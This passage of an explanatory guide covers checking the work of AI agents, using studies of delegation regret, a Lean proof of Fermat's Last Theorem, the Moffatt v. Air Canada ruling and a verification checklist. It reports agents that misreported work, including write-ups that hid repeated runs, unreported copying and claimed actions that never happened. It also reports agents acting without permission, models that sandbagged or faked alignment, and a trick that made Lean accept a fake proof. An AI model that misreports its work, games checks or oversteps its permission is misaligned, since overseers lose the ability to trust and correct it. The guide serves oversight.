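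People tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice (the correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61 across the 23 categories). Failures rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without permission and reporting actions that never happened. However, nearly half the ratings came from people who hadn't experienced the failure they were rating, and they tended to give higher ratings for both severity and difficulty of noticing. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect unfamiliarity. Checking for these failures deliberately is still sensible, because an operator who waits for a visible problem would probably miss them.

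Some participants already do this. One threw away an agent's work because it went beyond the task, and now always reads the list of changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues suggest that software could make such checks easier by showing evidence the system recorded, such as screenshots, beside the agent's report.

### Good results that users regret

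An operator may be unhappy with an agent's actions even when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
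|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Choose the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this as a risk. The submission task had higher stakes, but the agent only recommended a file, so the student could check it before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. They suspect that students reacted this way because they couldn't undo the action and another person would see it.

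This is weaker evidence of regret than it seems. The task told students to have the email sent, and one student admitted asking for that but still expected a chance to review it. The agent arguably stayed within its instructions, even though it did more than the students would have approved at that moment. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some students may have disliked the email itself. The researchers inferred regret from written comments, as the ratings didn't include a question about it. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second.

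The schedule was useful, but eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had also saved a file they hadn't asked for. Similarly, the database agent could delete the right databases but also email every owner in the operator's name. A comparison of the server would not show those emails, so the operator should also check the log for messages and other actions outside the server.

### A proof and a research result

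Work is much easier to check when a program can verify all of it. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and the proof is 13 million lines long.

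Nobody has to read those lines or believe the agents' account of them, but somebody does have to check three other things:

- **The statement.** A flawless proof of the wrong theorem is useless. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a program confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean.
- **The assumptions.** The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for unproved steps.
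- **The checker.** Two other programs checked the work independently of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the last two matter. It describes a tiny fake proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. In one unusual case, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty result, while the compiled version returned the whole text. The fake proof combined the two results into a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed the trick, because the fake depended on an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof does not depend on that axiom, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days.

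Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which two agents tried to invent a better way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips, and the researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

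The agents' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in one run, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. The logs show that both agents recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence could still have been misled, so the researchers had to go through the runs themselves.

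Newer models' results still need checking. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the same task, but it took its method from a partial copy of the human one and didn't mention this. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees on real tasks from the group's own work.

### The principal-agent problem

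Checking the result may show what went wrong but not who should have prevented it. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives work to an agent who may have different interests and usually knows more about how the work is going. Tomašev and colleagues describe how the agent may put its own motives first and withhold information. For example, a mechanic who charges by the hour may recommend a repair that the car doesn't need.

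They argue that most current AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, although in experiments some models have deliberately done worse on tests or pretended to share their trainers' aims. An agent without such a motive can cause the same trouble if its training rewarded something slightly different from what people wanted, such as reports that look successful. The operator is at the same disadvantage as the car owner, because the log may contain 460 tool calls while the closing message has only five lines.

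The usual remedies work less well on software. A mechanic who cheats can lose customers, but an AI model has no income or reputation to protect. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard made the point about reputation to Fortune (2026) when discussing proofs, where models tend to fill gaps with plausible text. Incentives therefore have to work on the people and companies behind the agent, whose interests may differ from the operator's. For example, a deployer that charges for computing time earns money from an agent that runs all night without progress.

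### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, an operator with little control absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

Approval prompts can create such a position. Suppose a company gives an operator ten minutes to approve 460 actions, or 1.3 seconds for each. If one of them deletes the payroll data, the company can truthfully say that a person approved it. But the operator had no real chance to prevent the mistake, whereas whoever set the time limit could have allowed enough time to catch it.

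An operator deserves blame only if they had the evidence, enough time to read it, the authority to refuse and a way to stop the agent. An operator who had all of these and didn't look is at least partly responsible. In the Tempe crash, the operator was distracted, but Uber had also removed other protections, so it would be wrong to blame only one of them. Operators also shouldn't escape responsibility by keeping their instructions vague. Köbis and colleagues found that vague instructions make it easier to ask for dishonest results.

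### A ruling on a company's chatbot

Courts and tribunals have started to decide who pays for automated systems' mistakes. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later explained that the airline didn't allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

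Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and rejected it, a point that Khan (2024), in *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, put in the headline. The reasoning had three steps:

1. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, because the two had a commercial relationship.
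2. It broke that duty by not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. For this purpose, a chatbot is no different from an ordinary web page (McMillan's *A Word of Caution*).
3. Moffatt lost money by relying on the answer. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but according to Business Law Today's summary of the decision, customers can't be expected to check one part of a site against another. The tribunal refused to shift the cost to the customer, who had the least control over the chatbot, which is the opposite of what happens in a moral crumple zone.

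The ruling is narrow. It comes from a tribunal, not a court, and McMillan, a law firm, notes that it leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. It concerns wrong information given to a customer, not an agent that deletes something. It also doesn't settle how a company should share a loss with the maker of the model, or with an employee who approved the action. A company that runs an agent can reasonably expect its customers to hold it responsible, and should agree on how losses are shared in its contracts and internal rules before anything goes wrong.

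### A checklist for the test databases

- **Before the job:** Save the list of databases, backups and settings somewhere the agent can't change. Name one person who can approve deletions and another who decides what the agent can access.
- **Goal:** Are the 60 approved databases gone, and has the bill fallen for that reason?
- **Limits:** Is everything else unchanged, including backups, settings and other servers? Do the nightly reports still run?
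- **Report:** Does the log support each claim in the closing message? If the agent claims to have checked 60 databases, count how many it opened.
- **Side effects:** Did the agent send messages, create files, copy data or use a password that wasn't meant for this job?
- **Delayed harm:** Who might need a database only once a quarter or once a year? Ask them before the 90 days run out.
- **Responsibility:** Did the person who approved the deletions have the evidence, the time and the power to refuse? If not, change the process before the next clean-up.
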